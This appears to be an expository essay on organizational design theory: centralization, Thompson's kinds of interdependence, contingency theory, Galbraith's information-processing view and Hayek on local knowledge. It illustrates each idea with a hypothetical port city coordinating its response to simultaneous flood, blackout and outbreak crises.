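# When interdependent tasks require centralization: organizational design theory and simultaneous crises

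## What do centralization, interdependence and coupling mean?

Organizational design theory is the study of how organizations divide work among units and coordinate them. Scholars in management and sociology developed much of it in the 1950s and 1960s, often by studying manufacturing firms. One of its main questions is who should decide what when the tasks of several units depend on one another. Under *centralization*, one office above several units has the right to decide for them. Under *decentralization*, each unit has the right to decide its own actions, whether or not the units communicate. Most organizations lie somewhere between the two. *Interdependence* means that the result of one unit's work depends on what another unit does. Simultaneous crises are a difficult case because agencies that normally hardly affect one another may suddenly need the same equipment or undo one another's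 work.

Imagine a port city where, in one week, a river floods the low districts, the power fails across half the city, and an intestinal infection spreads from a ship's crew. A flood agency, a power utility and a health department each handle one crisis, and the mayor's office oversees all three agencies. The city owns twelve mobile generators, and every agency wants them.

### Command, allocation and information

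A newspaper that tells the mayor to centralize the response could mean several different things. Under central command, the mayor's office decides how to respond, including which districts to evacuate, which substations to repair first, and whether to close the schools. Under central allocation, the office divides the twelve generators among the agencies, but the health department still decides whether its share goes to the hospital or the clinics. Under central provision of information or standards, the office draws one map of flooded streets and dead power lines, or sets one format for casualty reports, and lets the agencies choose their responses and divide the generators.

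A city can have any of these without the others, and an argument for one may not support the rest. For example, three agencies have good reason to work from the same map, but that doesn't mean the mayor's staff know which substation to repair.

In *Structure in 5's*, a synthesis of research on organization design, Mintzberg (1980) defines decentralization as the dispersal of power over decisions. He treats the physical dispersal of services as a separate matter, so a health department with thirty clinics can still be highly centralized. He calls decentralization selective when power over different decisions lies in different places, as it would in the port city if the mayor allocated generators while the flood agency ordered evacuations.

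Mintzberg lists five ways of coordinating work. One is direct orders, and another is *mutual adjustment*, in which people exchange information and change what they are doing as the work proceeds. The other three rely on standards for the work process, its output or the skills of the people doing it. For example, nurses from two hospitals can run a ward together with little discussion because they had similar training. Standards also give power to the people who write them, since whoever designs a casualty form decides what the agencies count. Mintzberg observes that the analysts who write standards gain this power informally, even where formal authority stays at the top.

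Sharing information doesn't always resolve disagreement. Daft and Lengel (1986), in *Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Design*, distinguish uncertainty, where people know the question but lack the answer, from equivocality, where people interpret the situation differently and may not agree on what the question is. The mayor's map can show how deep the water is in each street, but it can't settle whether the outbreak is mainly a problem of dirty water or of crowded shelters, and more data may even deepen that disagreement. Daft and Lengel argue that managers resolve equivocality by exchanging views until they share a definition of the problem.

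### How one crisis depends on another

In 1967, James Thompson classified interdependence by how work passes between units, but for simultaneous crises it helps to ask first what links them.

*Spillover* is harm from one crisis that causes or worsens another. For example, floodwater enters a substation and cuts the power, the waterworks loses its pumps, and the infection spreads faster. *Shared-resource dependence* means that two crises draw on the same limited people, equipment, money or attention. The infection and the flood had separate causes, but a generator used at the hospital is unavailable to a pumping station. *Decision interaction* means that the best response to one crisis depends on the response chosen for another.

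Connected crises don't necessarily have to be managed together, though people often assume they do. Here is an example with invented figures. Suppose the flood has stopped the waterworks, and the health department must choose between handing out chlorine tablets and handing out bottled water. If the flood agency clears the waterworks by Monday, 300 people fall ill with tablets and 400 with bottled water. If it clears the waterworks by Thursday, the figures are 600 and 800. The causal link is strong, since delay doubles the illness. But tablets are better in both cases, so the health department can choose correctly without knowing the flood agency's plan, although it does need the plan to decide how many beds to prepare. The flood agency should know that waiting until Thursday means 300 more people ill, but it can get that number in one telephone call.

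Let *a* be the flood agency's response, *b* the health department's response, and *H(a, b)* the total harm. Decision interaction exists when the *b* that minimizes *H* depends on *a*. In the tablets case, the same *b* minimizes *H* whatever *a* is.

It does change in the case of shelters. Suppose the flood agency can move evacuees to one stadium or to forty schools, and the health department can either screen people as they arrive or send mobile clinics around the city. The schools are closer, so fewer people get hurt on the way, but the screening team is too small to cover all forty.

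| Shelter plan | Injured in the flood | Ill, if the health department screens arrivals | Ill, if it sends mobile clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stadium | 60 | 50 | 200 |
| Forty schools | 30 | 150 | 90 |

Now the health department needs to know the flood agency's choice before making its own, because screening is the right choice for the stadium but not for the schools. If the flood agency picks the schools without telling anyone and the health department screens, 180 people are harmed. If the flood agency announces its choice, the health department switches to clinics and the total falls to 120. The best combination is the stadium with screening, which reduces the total to 110.

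So communication alone captures most of the gain here, and the two agencies keep all their authority. The last ten cases remain because the flood agency looks only at its own column. This is an extreme form of *own-unit bias*, the extra weight managers give to their own unit's results. A flood agency that knew the table and cared equally about illness would pick the stadium without being ordered to. With other figures, the remainder could be much larger than ten, which would make the case for a joint decision much stronger. Decision interaction is a reason to consider a joint decision, but it doesn't establish that one is needed.

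All of this assumes there is time for a telephone call, which depends on how fast a disturbance spreads and how much slack there is. If the waterworks has a tank holding 36 hours of clean water, the utility has 36 hours to restore power before anyone drinks unsafe water. Without the tank, the same power cut affects the taps almost at once. The causal chain is the same in both cases, but only the system without a tank has *tight coupling*, in which a disturbance in one part reaches another quickly, with little slack or time to intervene. The sociologist Charles Perrow made tight coupling central to his theory of accidents.

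How tightly two tasks are coupled depends on how long a disturbance takes to travel between them compared with how long people need to notice it, decide and act. An hour is long for a valve that closes automatically but very short for a committee. The city could loosen the link by building a tank or keeping a generator permanently at the waterworks. Tight coupling complicates the case both for and against centralization, because it leaves little time for the agencies to consult one another or for a report to reach the mayor and an order to come back.

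### Contingency theory

The mayor can't tell from these definitions which arrangement works best. According to contingency theory, the best structure depends on the task and its surroundings. The theory began as a reaction against early management writers' search for general principles that would suit any organization, which critics later labelled "the one best way". In *Returning to the Frontier of Contingency Theory of Organizational and Institutional Designs*, Van de Ven, Ganco and Hinings (2013) state the theory's core proposition that a unit's performance results from the fit between its external context and its internal arrangements. Three studies did most to establish the idea.

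Joan Woodward's research project began at the South East Essex Technical College, where a research unit had opened in 1953 with money that came partly from the Marshall Plan, according to the *Introduction* (2010) to a volume of essays in her honour. Woodward examined 100 British manufacturing firms, recording features such as the number of levels in the hierarchy, the use of written communication and the span of control, which is the number of people who report to one supervisor. The structures varied a great deal, and Van de Ven and colleagues report that Woodward found technology to be the primary factor behind the differences, with firms ranging from small-batch production through mass production to continuous processes such as refining.

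One of those patterns is that first-line supervisors' span of control rises toward mass production and falls again in process industries. Collins and Hull (1986), in *Technology and Span of Control*, describe this curve as widely replicated. In their own study of 95 New Jersey firms, though, they tried to explain it by how variable the tasks were, and then by size, complexity and automation. The pattern is better supported than the claim that technology alone produces it.

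Burns and Stalker (1961), in *The Management of Innovation*, studied firms, including electronics companies, as their markets and techniques changed. They described two opposite forms of management. In the mechanistic form, which suits stable conditions, each person has a precisely defined task, instructions come down the hierarchy, and the superior reconciles the separate pieces of work. In the organic form, people keep redefining their tasks through contact with one another, they communicate sideways as much as up and down, and authority goes to whoever proves best informed about the problem. This form suits changing conditions, which produce problems that no existing job description covers.

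A design engineer told Burns and Stalker how the mechanistic form goes wrong. Designers handed finished designs to production and regarded them as production's responsibility. When unsuspected faults came back, the designers saw them as an annoyance caused by somebody who couldn't do his job, when they were really design problems. The power utility and the flood agency could easily treat a wet substation in the same way. But Burns and Stalker did not think the organic form was superior, and they concluded that there is "no optimum type of management system". Managers in organic firms were often anxious about what they were supposed to be doing, and nothing in the research suggested that stable firms should adopt the form.

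In 1967, Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch compared ten American firms making plastics, food and containers. According to the dictionary entry *contingency theory*, they found that the more uncertain a firm's market, technology and science, the more its sales, production and research departments needed to differ from one another. The more the departments differed, the more the firm needed ways to integrate them and settle their conflicts. This finding is more complicated than "uncertainty calls for decentralization". In the port city, it would mean that an unfamiliar outbreak calls for a health department that works in its own way and for more effort to connect that department with everyone else. A superior with command over both sides could provide that connection, but Mintzberg lists liaison posts, task forces and standing committees as milder devices.

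Later research added factors that conflict in a crisis. In Mintzberg's summary, complex environments are associated with decentralized structures, while laboratory evidence suggests that hostile environments may lead organizations to centralize temporarily. A week of flood, blackout and infection is both complex and hostile. The laboratory evidence also concerns what organizations tend to do under threat, which may not be what helps them.

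Critics' most basic complaint is that "fit" is vague. *An Examination of Alternative Forms of Fit in Contingency Theory* separates selection, interaction and systems concepts of fit, and the choice among them matters. Drazin and Van de Ven (1985) found no effect on performance when they tested for fit between single pairs of factors, but they found significant support when they treated fit as the consistency of many factors at once. The measures of structure are also unsettled. Kessler, Nixon and Nord (2017), in *Examining Organic and Mechanistic Structures*, reviewed the research that uses Burns and Stalker's two forms and found that researchers had measured them inconsistently, which makes the results hard to combine.

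Many studies also measured structure and performance at only one moment and treated fit as a fixed state, so they cannot show what caused what. Mintzberg suggests that influence runs both ways, since organic firms also seek out changing markets where they can outmaneuver bureaucracies. Van de Ven and colleagues report support for the theory in relatively simple and stable organizations but only limited support in complex and changing ones, which weakens the case for applying it to crises.

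Different parts of the environment can call for different structures, as they do in the port city. Van de Ven and colleagues describe John Child's studies of manufacturers and airlines in the 1970s, which found that the firms that performed well gave up some fit with their environment to keep their structure internally consistent. The weaker firms had tried to meet each demand separately.

Lex Donaldson, contingency theory's most persistent defender, has answered the charge that it is static with a model called SARFIT (structural adaptation to regain fit). When an organization's circumstances change, its structure stops fitting, performance suffers, and managers alter the structure until it fits again. This gives the theory an account of change, but it doesn't fix the weakness of evidence collected at a single point in time. The process is also slow. Managers reorganize in response to falling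 performance, which in a week-long emergency means after there have been casualties. A city would have to settle beforehand which decisions move to the mayor's office in an emergency and which stay with the agencies. Burns and Stalker saw no obstacle in principle to such a mixture. Firms in their research frequently used mechanistic and organic forms at once, and could move between them as conditions changed.

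## How did Thompson match kinds of interdependence to kinds of coordination?

To decide before an emergency which units will work together, a city needs a way to classify the links between them. James Thompson, who taught sociology and business administration at Indiana University, offered one in *Organizations in Action* (1967). He classified interdependence by how work passes between units and matched each kind to a method of coordination. He then derived a rule for grouping units from how much effort each method takes.

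### Three kinds of link

*Pooled interdependence* links units that pass no work to one another but depend on the same organization. The health department's thirty clinics, for example, need nothing from one another, but if one overspends or loses the public's trust, the others suffer too. The U.S. Army's *Mission command and logistics interdependencies* compares such units to swimmers in individual events at a swim meet, who only have to keep out of one another's way.

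In *sequential interdependence*, one unit's output is another's input. For example, the waterworks can't restart its pumps until the power utility restores electricity, but the utility needs nothing back from the waterworks.

In *reciprocal interdependence*, work passes in both directions. The flood agency's pump crews need electricity, and the utility's repair crews need dry substations. Repairing a line changes which pumps can run, and pumping changes which lines the crews can repair.

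Thompson treated the three kinds of interdependence as a cumulative (Guttman) scale. Units with a reciprocal link also have sequential and pooled links, and units with a sequential link also have a pooled one. For example, the pump and repair crews hand work to each other in a definite order at any given moment, and they also spend from the same city budget.

Thompson matched pooled interdependence to standardization, sequential interdependence to planning, and reciprocal interdependence to mutual adjustment. He put them in this order because they place "increasingly heavy burdens on communication and decision" (quoted in Wenger 1985, *Communication and Control in Organizations*). A casualty form for the clinics takes one decision at the start of the week, and a thirty-first clinic can use it with almost no extra work. A schedule for the waterworks takes more effort, because somebody has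 to estimate when the power will return and issue a new schedule whenever the repairs slip. The pump and repair crews have to decide again whenever either learns something. Mutual adjustment also takes more effort as more units join, since six units form 15 pairs that may need to talk and twelve form 66.

Thompson's scale is less helpful for units that compete for the same equipment. If three agencies want the same twelve generators, their interdependence is pooled, the weakest kind, but a common rule will satisfy them all only while there are enough generators for everyone.

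### The grouping rule

Since mutual adjustment takes the most effort, Thompson's rule starts with the units that need it. *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019) places reciprocally dependent positions "tangent to one another" in a common group. Thompson never defined "tangent", but Wenger takes it to mean close together in space. The group should also be local and "conditionally autonomous", meaning roughly that its members run their own work within limits that the larger organization sets.

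Here is how the rule would apply to six units in the port city.

| Units | What links them | Kind of link |
|---|---|---|
| Pump crews and repair crews | Pumps need power, and repairs need dry substations | Reciprocal |
| Shelter managers and screening teams | Where families sleep affects whom the teams can reach, and each infection they find makes the managers move people | Reciprocal |
| Repair crews and waterworks | The waterworks restarts after the power returns | Sequential |
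| Screening teams and hospital wards | The teams send sick people to the wards | Sequential |
| Waterworks and shelter managers | The shelters open their taps when the water is clean | Sequential |
| All six | They spend from one emergency budget | Pooled |

The city first handles the reciprocal links by putting the pump crews and repair crews in one depot, and the shelter managers and screening teams in one building. If these two groups were also reciprocally linked, Thompson would have the city combine them into a larger group, kept as local and autonomous as possible.

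The city handles the sequential links next. The waterworks joins the depot and the hospital joins the shelter group, which makes two clusters of three units, and each cluster follows a schedule. The city handles the pooled links last, by giving both clusters the same accounting rules and the same casualty form.

Some links always run between clusters. The waterworks and the shelters, for example, have a sequential link but are now in different clusters. Thompson expected a committee to handle a sequential link like this and a task force to handle a reciprocal one. Where people who do similar work end up in different clusters, such as electricians at the depot and at the hospital, he expected common rules that apply across clusters, with liaison posts to connect the groups to whoever writes the rules.

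Cities group people by profession, so pump crews normally belong to the flood agency and repair crews to the power utility. Under Thompson's rule, they would work side by side for the week. Only two of the 15 pairs would need to be in constant contact.

Thompson's rule is explicit enough to program. *Organizational Structure and Technology* describes a computer model that applies his propositions to data on a factory's workflow and produces a structure for the factory. Getting the data is the hard part. In 1978 a researcher named Gosselin spent months in a teaching hospital working out how the members of one cardiac surgery team depended on one another. A city in the middle of a flood doesn't have time for a study that long.

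### What the rule leaves for the centre

Thompson's rule calls for mutual adjustment within a small group close to the work when units depend on one another most strongly. Stronger interdependence therefore does not mean that units need a common superior more to decide for them. The mayor's office writes the common rules and convenes the committee. The pump and repair crews may well share a supervisor, but that supervisor works in the depot rather than in the mayor's office.

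Other propositions support the same conclusion. Thompson expected centralization where an organization could separate its core work from its dealings with the outside world "except for scheduling", a fairly weak connection. He expected self-sufficient clusters, each with its own domain, where the major components of a complex organization depend on one another reciprocally. Where the surroundings vary widely or unpredictably, he expected localized units to monitor them and plan responses.

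One of Thompson's propositions is that an organization with dispersed power cannot act unless it has an effective inner circle. He also observed that in emergencies people give authority over resources to whoever happens to know both what is needed and what is available. In the port city, that person could easily be a clerk at the generator depot.

The city can use a small group only when the reciprocal links are few and clustered, as I arranged them in the table. If all six units had to adjust to one another hour by hour, the group would have to include all six. The city could then bring everyone into one large room, give each cluster its own pumps and nurses so that it needed the others less, or refer conflicts to the mayor's office until the office was overloaded. Thompson's rule is therefore a weak guide to the worst cases, in which everything affects everything else.

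Wenger's more basic objection is that Thompson's rule minimizes the effort of communicating and deciding, but Thompson never weighs that effort against the harm of coordinating badly. A missed message in a factory might spoil a batch of parts, but in the shelter example, the missed message about the move to schools harmed 60 more people. When mistakes can do this much harm, the city should communicate more than it would under Thompson's rule.

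Wenger also points out that Thompson assumed the members of an organization share a common language. The pump crews may call a street clear when vehicles can pass, while the screening teams call it clear when the sewage has gone. If both work in the same building, they have a chance to notice the difference, but they won't see it in a schedule entry like "clear by Monday."

### Tests in an employment agency and in hospitals

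Thompson's book contains 59 numbered propositions and 34 subsidiary ones, which were tested later. According to Miner's *Sociological Open Systems Theory*, these propositions were conceptual, whereas March and Simon based those in their comparable 1958 book on the empirical research then available.

Van de Ven, Delbecq and Koenig (1976), in *Determinants of Coordination Modes within Organizations*, studied 197 work units in a large state employment security agency. They compared how much the units relied on rules and plans, contacts between individuals, and meetings, and related this to task uncertainty, work interdependence and unit size. They also added a level to the top of Thompson's scale. Rice, Zackrison and Seibold (2017), in *Coordination*, describe it as "team" interdependence, in which people work on something jointly and at the same time, as players in a sports team do.

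The results broadly fit Thompson's matching. Units with more interdependent work used meetings more. Where tasks were more uncertain, people relied more on horizontal contact and meetings and less on rules and the hierarchy. Larger units relied more on rules and plans. But all 197 units belonged to one agency, and the study explains which methods units used, not whether they worked, so units with more interdependent work might hold more meetings and get little from them.

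Linda Argote's 1982 study of 30 emergency units, *Input Uncertainty and Organizational Coordination in Hospital Emergency Units*, distinguished programmed coordination, which follows rules and plans set beforehand, from improvised coordination, which staff work out as they go. Programmed coordination contributed more to effectiveness where the mix of incoming patients was predictable, and improvised coordination contributed more where it was unpredictable.

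This is the more relevant study for crises, but it supports a slightly different claim from Thompson's. Argote's explanatory variable was uncertainty about incoming patients, and two emergency units can have the same links between doctors, nurses and laboratory while facing very different patients. So the kind of link alone doesn't determine the method of coordination. If the port city's infection is familiar, the shelter managers and screening teams may be able to work mostly from a protocol even though their link is reciprocal.

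Later hospital research also complicates the matching. Gittell (2002), in *Coordinating Mechanisms in Care Provider Groups*, found that routines improved performance by enhancing interaction among the people caring for patients, whereas design theorists had expected routines to replace conversation. A common checklist, for example, might give a nurse a reason to ask the surgeon about the next step. If the same is true of city agencies, standard forms may not reduce their need to talk to each other.

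The right method can also change during the work. Adler (1995), in *Interdepartmental Interdependence and Coordination*, studied product development in nine printed circuit board operations and four that made aircraft hydraulic tubing. Departments coordinated through standards, schedules, mutual adaptation and teams. The tasks and methods of coordination typically changed over the life of a project, whereas in ongoing operations they stay relatively stable. A crisis is surely closer to a project. The pump and repair crews may need constant contact on the first day and only a schedule by the fifth.

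Fritz Scharpf's 1977 study of the West German transport ministry offers evidence that group boundaries matter. Officials were four times as likely to see a shortage of information when dealing with another division as when dealing with their own, and policy conflicts were more than twice as frequent between divisions as within them. Part of the difference may arise because issues that cross divisions are harder to begin with. Still, the findings fit Thompson's assumption that placing interdependent tasks in the same group makes the link between them easier to manage.

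### Dependencies between tasks

Thompson described interdependence between units. In 1994, Thomas Malone and Kevin Crowston proposed coordination theory, which defines coordination as "managing dependencies between activities". Crowston, Rubleske and Howison (2005), in *Coordination Theory*, explain that placing dependencies between tasks rather than units makes it easier to see what happens when a manager reassigns a task. If the flood agency takes over the screening of evacuees, the tasks still depend on each other, but the dependency no longer crosses an agency boundary.

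Malone and Crowston's list is also wider than Thompson's. It includes tasks that share a resource, have to happen at the same time, or are parts of a larger task. They divide what Thompson would call a sequential link into three problems. When the waterworks supplies the shelters, the water has to be fit to drink, it has to reach the buildings, and the shelter managers have to learn that it has arrived. Each problem has its own possible solutions. A quality standard can help ensure that the water is fit to drink. To learn that it has arrived, the managers can keep checking the taps or the waterworks can notify them. Crowston and his co-authors describe the same choice in restaurants, where a cook can shout that an order is ready or a waiter can keep looking into the kitchen.

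This is more useful than Thompson's scale for redesigning a particular process, because it offers several solutions for each dependency, but it is less useful as a theory of structure. Rice and colleagues object that dependencies and circumstances combine in too many ways for anyone to catalogue, and that such typologies explain little about how people in an organization would find and use the right mechanism.

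Thompson and his followers mostly assumed that the technology determined the pattern of dependencies. Staudenmayer (1997), in *Managing Multiple Interdependencies in Large Scale Software Development Projects*, studied six projects at Microsoft and Lucent Technologies through 71 interviews, observation and project documents. The best-performing teams designed the pattern themselves, making early decisions that left fewer tasks to coordinate. Other teams mainly reacted to problems as they came up. Six projects are too few to establish much, and Staudenmayer presents the results as hypotheses. But a city can also reduce the coordination it needs, for example by installing a permanent generator at the waterworks.

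### When must one unit predict another?

Thompson's scale ranks links without measuring them. Victor and Blackburn (1987), in *Interdependence*, repeat a question that earlier critics had put to it, which is whether three pooled links amount to more or less than one reciprocal link. Their alternative measures interdependence by results, and it separates three influences on a unit. Let *R* be the difference that the unit's own choice makes to its results, *F* the difference that the other unit's choice makes whatever the first unit does, and *B* the effect of how the two choices combine. The index of dependence is

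(*F*² + *B*²) / (*R*² + *F*² + *B*²),

which runs from 0 for complete independence to 1 for complete dependence. In their scheme, pooled links involve only *R*, sequential links add *F*, and reciprocal links add *B*.

The table below applies the index to the health department's two choices in the port city. The figures are average differences in the number of people ill.

| Health department's choice | *R* | *F* | *B* | Index |
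|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tablets or bottled water | 150 | 350 | 50 | 0.85 |
| Screening or clinics | 45 | 5 | 105 | 0.85 |

The department is equally dependent in both cases, but it needs to know the flood agency's plan only for the shelters. Its best choice changes with that plan only when *B* is larger than *R*, so the department can't tell from the total amount of dependence whether it needs to ask.

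The direction in which work flows between two agencies doesn't show everything they need to coordinate. Evacuees pass from the flood agency to the health department and don't come back, so Thompson would presumably have called the agencies' interdependence in sheltering them sequential and prescribed a schedule. A schedule of arrivals would help with staffing, but the health department also has to know what kind of building the evacuees are going to.

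Phanish Puranam, Marlo Raveendran and Thorbjørn Knudsen centre their theory in *Organization Design* (2012) on *epistemic interdependence*, which exists when one agent's best action depends on predicting what another agent will do. They argue that organizations need communication, or some other source of shared knowledge, where people have to predict one another, which may not be where their tasks affect each other most.

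How the city judges its agencies also affects which of them has to predict the other. A flood agency judged only on injuries will choose the schools whatever the health department does. If the city instead judges both agencies on the total number of people harmed, the flood agency's best choice depends on the health department. The stadium is best if the health department screens arrivals (110 harmed), but if it sends clinics, the stadium leads to 260 people harmed and the schools to 120. The flood agency now also has to predict what the health department will do. Removing own-unit bias gives the two agencies the same interests, but it also means they can fail because the flood agency predicts wrongly.

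Gulati, Wohlgezogen and Zhelyazkov (2012), in *The Two Facets of Collaboration*, make a similar point about alliances between firms, where partners with perfectly aligned interests still have to coordinate their actions. Interdependence also need not produce conflict, though Thompson thought conflict grew in proportion to it. Victor and Blackburn counter with the example of a sales manager and a credit manager who depend on each other equally over two orders, but agree about the one from a reliable customer and quarrel about the one from a doubtful customer.

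The two agencies may be able to predict each other correctly without a meeting or a superior. The city could adopt a standing rule that evacuees go to the stadium whenever it is dry, and the health department would then know to prepare for screening. This would be standardization, which requires the least communication and decision-making of Thompson's methods, even though the situation seemed to require mutual adjustment. It works as long as both agencies know whether the stadium is dry and whoever wrote the rule foresaw their situation.

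## How much can a centre decide before it becomes the bottleneck?

The stadium rule doesn't help if the stadium is dry but has no electricity. Somebody has to decide where the evacuees go instead, and in most organizations staff refer that question to a superior. Jay Galbraith, an American organization theorist, explained an organization's structure by how many such questions it can handle. He set out this view in a book, *Designing Complex Organizations* (1973), and an article, *Organization Design: An Information Processing View* (1974).

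Galbraith defined uncertainty as the difference between the information a task requires and the information the organization already has. If the health department knows how an infection spreads and how many people will come to each shelter, it can plan most of the work in advance. If it doesn't, it has to find out and revise its decisions while people are arriving. The more uncertain the task, the more information has to pass between decision makers during the work. Galbraith also drew on Herbert Simon, who studied how people make decisions with limited time and attention, for the premise that people can process only a limited amount of information. Structure matters because it determines who receives the questions and how soon those people have more than they can answer.

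### How exceptions reach the top

Rules let staff handle familiar situations without communicating at the time. When the rules don't settle a situation, called an *exception*, staff refer it to their superior, and it continues upward until it reaches somebody with authority over every unit it affects. A question about two pump crews stops at the head of the flood agency. The dark stadium affects all three agencies, so it goes to the mayor's office. So the more the crises interact, the more questions reach the level with the fewest people to answer them.

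Managers can reduce these referrals by setting goals. If the mayor's office and the utility agree that the stadium will have power by six on Tuesday evening, the health department can schedule its screening team without asking how the repair is going, and the utility can do the repair in its own way. Galbraith saw goals as an addition to rules and referral. Goals let the units decide more, but only while the units meet them. If the repair slips to Wednesday, the mayor's office has another exception to deal with.

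### A queue at the mayor's office

Referral breaks down when questions arrive faster than the office can answer them, but delays become serious well before that point. Suppose the mayor's office can settle ten exceptions a day on average, one at a time. They arrive at random, and the time each one needs also varies at random. The average delay in days, from an exception's arrival to its answer, is then

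1 / (10 − arrivals per day).

| Arrivals per day | Share of time the office is busy | Average delay in days | Average number unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 0.14 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 | 1 |
| 6 | 60% | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 | 19 |

Delays rise this steeply because the office can't save idle time for when it's busy. If the staff have nothing to settle in the morning and six questions arrive in the afternoon, most of the six have to wait. An office that is busy 90% of the time has little spare time to clear the backlog.

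If each of the three crises produces three exceptions a day, an agency waits 0.14 days for an answer when the flood is the only crisis, or about three and a half hours if the office works around the clock. With the flood and the blackout, the wait is six hours, and with all three crises it is a day. Each agency then waits seven times as long as it would if its crisis were the only one, even though it asks no more questions than before and the questions are no harder. A mayor's office that handled three separate emergencies well may therefore do badly when they happen together.

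That calculation treats the crises as unrelated. If each pair of crises also produces one new question a day, such as whether to pump out a substation or a shelter first, the office receives twelve exceptions a day and falls behind by two each day. After a week, at least 14 are unsettled on average, and a new one waits about a day and a half.

The agencies may also all ask at once. If three events a day, such as burst embankments, each produce one question from every agency, the office still receives nine exceptions a day. But the average delay doubles to two days, because the questions arrive in groups of three.

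The same model also supports having a central office. If the city splits the office's capacity equally among the three agencies, each can settle three and a third exceptions a day. Each agency receives three, so the average delay is three days instead of one. The central office is faster because its staff don't sit idle while any agency has a backlog. But this assumes that the mayor's staff can answer a question about substations as quickly as the utility can. If each agency can settle four of its own exceptions a day, it matches the central office's one-day delay.

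Sorting the questions by urgency can also help. If one of the nine daily exceptions is urgent and the staff always drop everything for it, it takes 0.11 days on average, while the other eight take 1.11 days instead of 1. That added delay is small, but the method requires somebody who can tell which question is urgent.

These figures are long-run averages. An office that starts the week with an empty desk and receives nine exceptions a day has only about six unsettled when the week ends, so the formula overstates delays at the start of an emergency. It understates them if questions come in bursts. The model also leaves out changes in behaviour. Tired officials may hurry, which raises their capacity but produces worse answers. Impatient agencies may stop asking and act on a guess, or ask again every hour. The model also leaves out the new questions that some answers create.

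The delay depends on the gap between capacity and arrivals. If the office can settle 13 exceptions a day instead of 10, or if it receives 6 instead of 9, the average delay falls from a day to a quarter of a day. Galbraith's remedies for an overloaded hierarchy either raise its capacity or reduce the number of exceptions it receives.

### Four remedies for overload

*Slack resources* are spare time, stock or staff that let an organization tolerate problems instead of referring them upward. The waterworks' 36-hour tank, for example, lets the utility repair the hospital's line first without asking the mayor whether the waterworks can wait. The city pays for the tank whether or not there is a flood. Slack can also be a later deadline, which costs nothing to build but makes people wait longer for help. Galbraith argued that an organization that chooses no remedy gets this kind of slack anyway,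 because it misses its deadlines and overspends its budgets.

Under *self-contained tasks*, each group gets the resources it needs for its own work. If every agency has four of the twelve generators, nobody has to ask the mayor for one. This duplicates resources, and one agency's generators may stand idle while another agency is short, but failures also spread less. In *A Formal Model of Organizational Structure*, Malone (1986) gives the example of General Motors, where a breakdown at a factory making only Chevrolets would have no direct effect on the other divisions. In Malone's model, products affect one another only by sharing people or machines, so separating those resources removes the whole connection. Separate generators wouldn't remove it in the port city, where floodwater reaches the substation no matter who owns them.

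*Vertical information systems* let the people at the top process more information. The mayor's office might hire analysts, require hourly reports in one format, or buy software that compares the agencies' plans. The city pays for the staff and equipment, and reporting leaves the agencies less time to respond to the flood.

*Lateral relations* let units settle questions with one another at the level where the information is. Galbraith's list runs from direct contact between two managers, through liaison posts, task forces and permanent teams, to the matrix organization, in which some people report to two superiors. The main drawback is the time people spend meeting. The pump crews and repair crews have a lateral relation through the depot they share under Thompson's rule, and the questions they settle there don't reach the mayor's office.

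Of the four remedies, only vertical information systems clearly favour centralization, since they bring information up to the people who already have authority. Self-contained tasks and lateral relations move decisions down. Slack leaves formal authority where it is, but units need to ask permission less often. A city with an overloaded centre can therefore coordinate without a bigger headquarters. It might install a tank, put the crews in one depot, and leave the few remaining questions to the mayor's office.

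Tushman and Nadler (1978), in *Information Processing as an Integrating Concept in Organizational Design*, generalized this reasoning into the rule that an organization's capacity to process information should match what its work requires. Too little capacity leads to delays and poor decisions, while too much is wasteful, as when a task force meets every morning about an infection that a standard protocol would cover. They argued that no single design is best, since several structures can supply the same capacity and managers can choose among them.

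The rule is hard to test because nobody can count in advance the exceptions that a new kind of crisis will produce. Twenty-five years later, *Effect of the fit between information processing requirements and capacity* (2003) still described this fit and its effect on performance as under-researched.

### Hierarchy as a way to calculate faster

In the 1990s, economists built formal models of organizations as networks of people who can each process only a limited amount of information. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, judged a network by how many managers it needs and by the delay between receiving information and acting on it.

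One clerk adding up how many people lack clean water in 64 neighbourhoods has to do 63 additions in a row. If 32 clerks each add two figures, 16 of them add the results in pairs, and so on, the total is ready after six rounds. Doubling the number of neighbourhoods adds only one round. A hierarchy is useful here because it lets people work at the same time, whether or not anyone needs to give orders. Radner's model also includes the time managers spend on each message, so hiring more of them reduces the delay but adds to the total work. The efficient networks are hierarchies, but irregular ones in which some people skip an intermediate level when they report.

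*Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem* (Van Zandt, 1994) applied this approach to a centre that keeps dividing a resource among many units as their needs change. Under its formulas, if 64 shelters share a stock of bottled water and one office does all the calculations, the office's decisions use figures that are 10 periods old. If the city instead groups the shelters into eight divisions of eight, the centre divides the water among the divisions, and each division divides its share using figures that are only 7 periods old. This takes 225 calculations instead of 193. The centre's own figures are also older, up to 14 periods, because it has to wait for the divisions' totals.

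This is central allocation with some of the decisions left to the divisions. It can beat a single office even when every official has the same goal and instant access to the same data, but only because calculation takes time. Van Zandt also found that the best size for the organization falls when conditions change faster, since old figures lose their value sooner. Van Zandt and Radner (1999), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, weigh the advantages of size, including shared information and diversified risks, against the loss of recent information in larger organizations.

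Bolton and Dewatripont (1994), in *The Firm as a Communication Network*, are more favourable to the centre. In their model, people need time to absorb the information others send them, but get faster by specializing in one type. Efficient networks involve centralization, and people delegate tasks to subordinates only when they are overloaded themselves. On this account, a centre with more capacity should delegate less.

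### What the centre can't easily learn

The models above assume that a unit can report its circumstances. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning of a whole economy, partly because much of what matters can't be reported. His examples of "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place" include knowing about a machine that isn't fully used, or a surplus stock that people can draw on when supplies fail. In the port city, *local information* means knowledge of this kind. The mayor's list may show twelve generators available, while a depot clerk knows that one is hard to start and another is behind a flooded gate.

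Hayek thought statistics lose this knowledge because their compilers have to lump together things that differ in location and quality. The mayor could ask for a more detailed list, but the gate may be clear again by the time it arrives. As *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) summarizes the argument, a centre in a changing environment has trouble both collecting the knowledge and reacting in time.

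Hayek argued that the "man on the spot" needs both local knowledge and enough information about everyone else to fit his decisions into the larger pattern, and that in a market, prices supply this information. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises and users use less of it, although hardly any of them know why tin has become scarce. The choice between central and decentralized planning then depends on whether it is easier to give the centre all the local knowledge or to give local people the little extra that they need.

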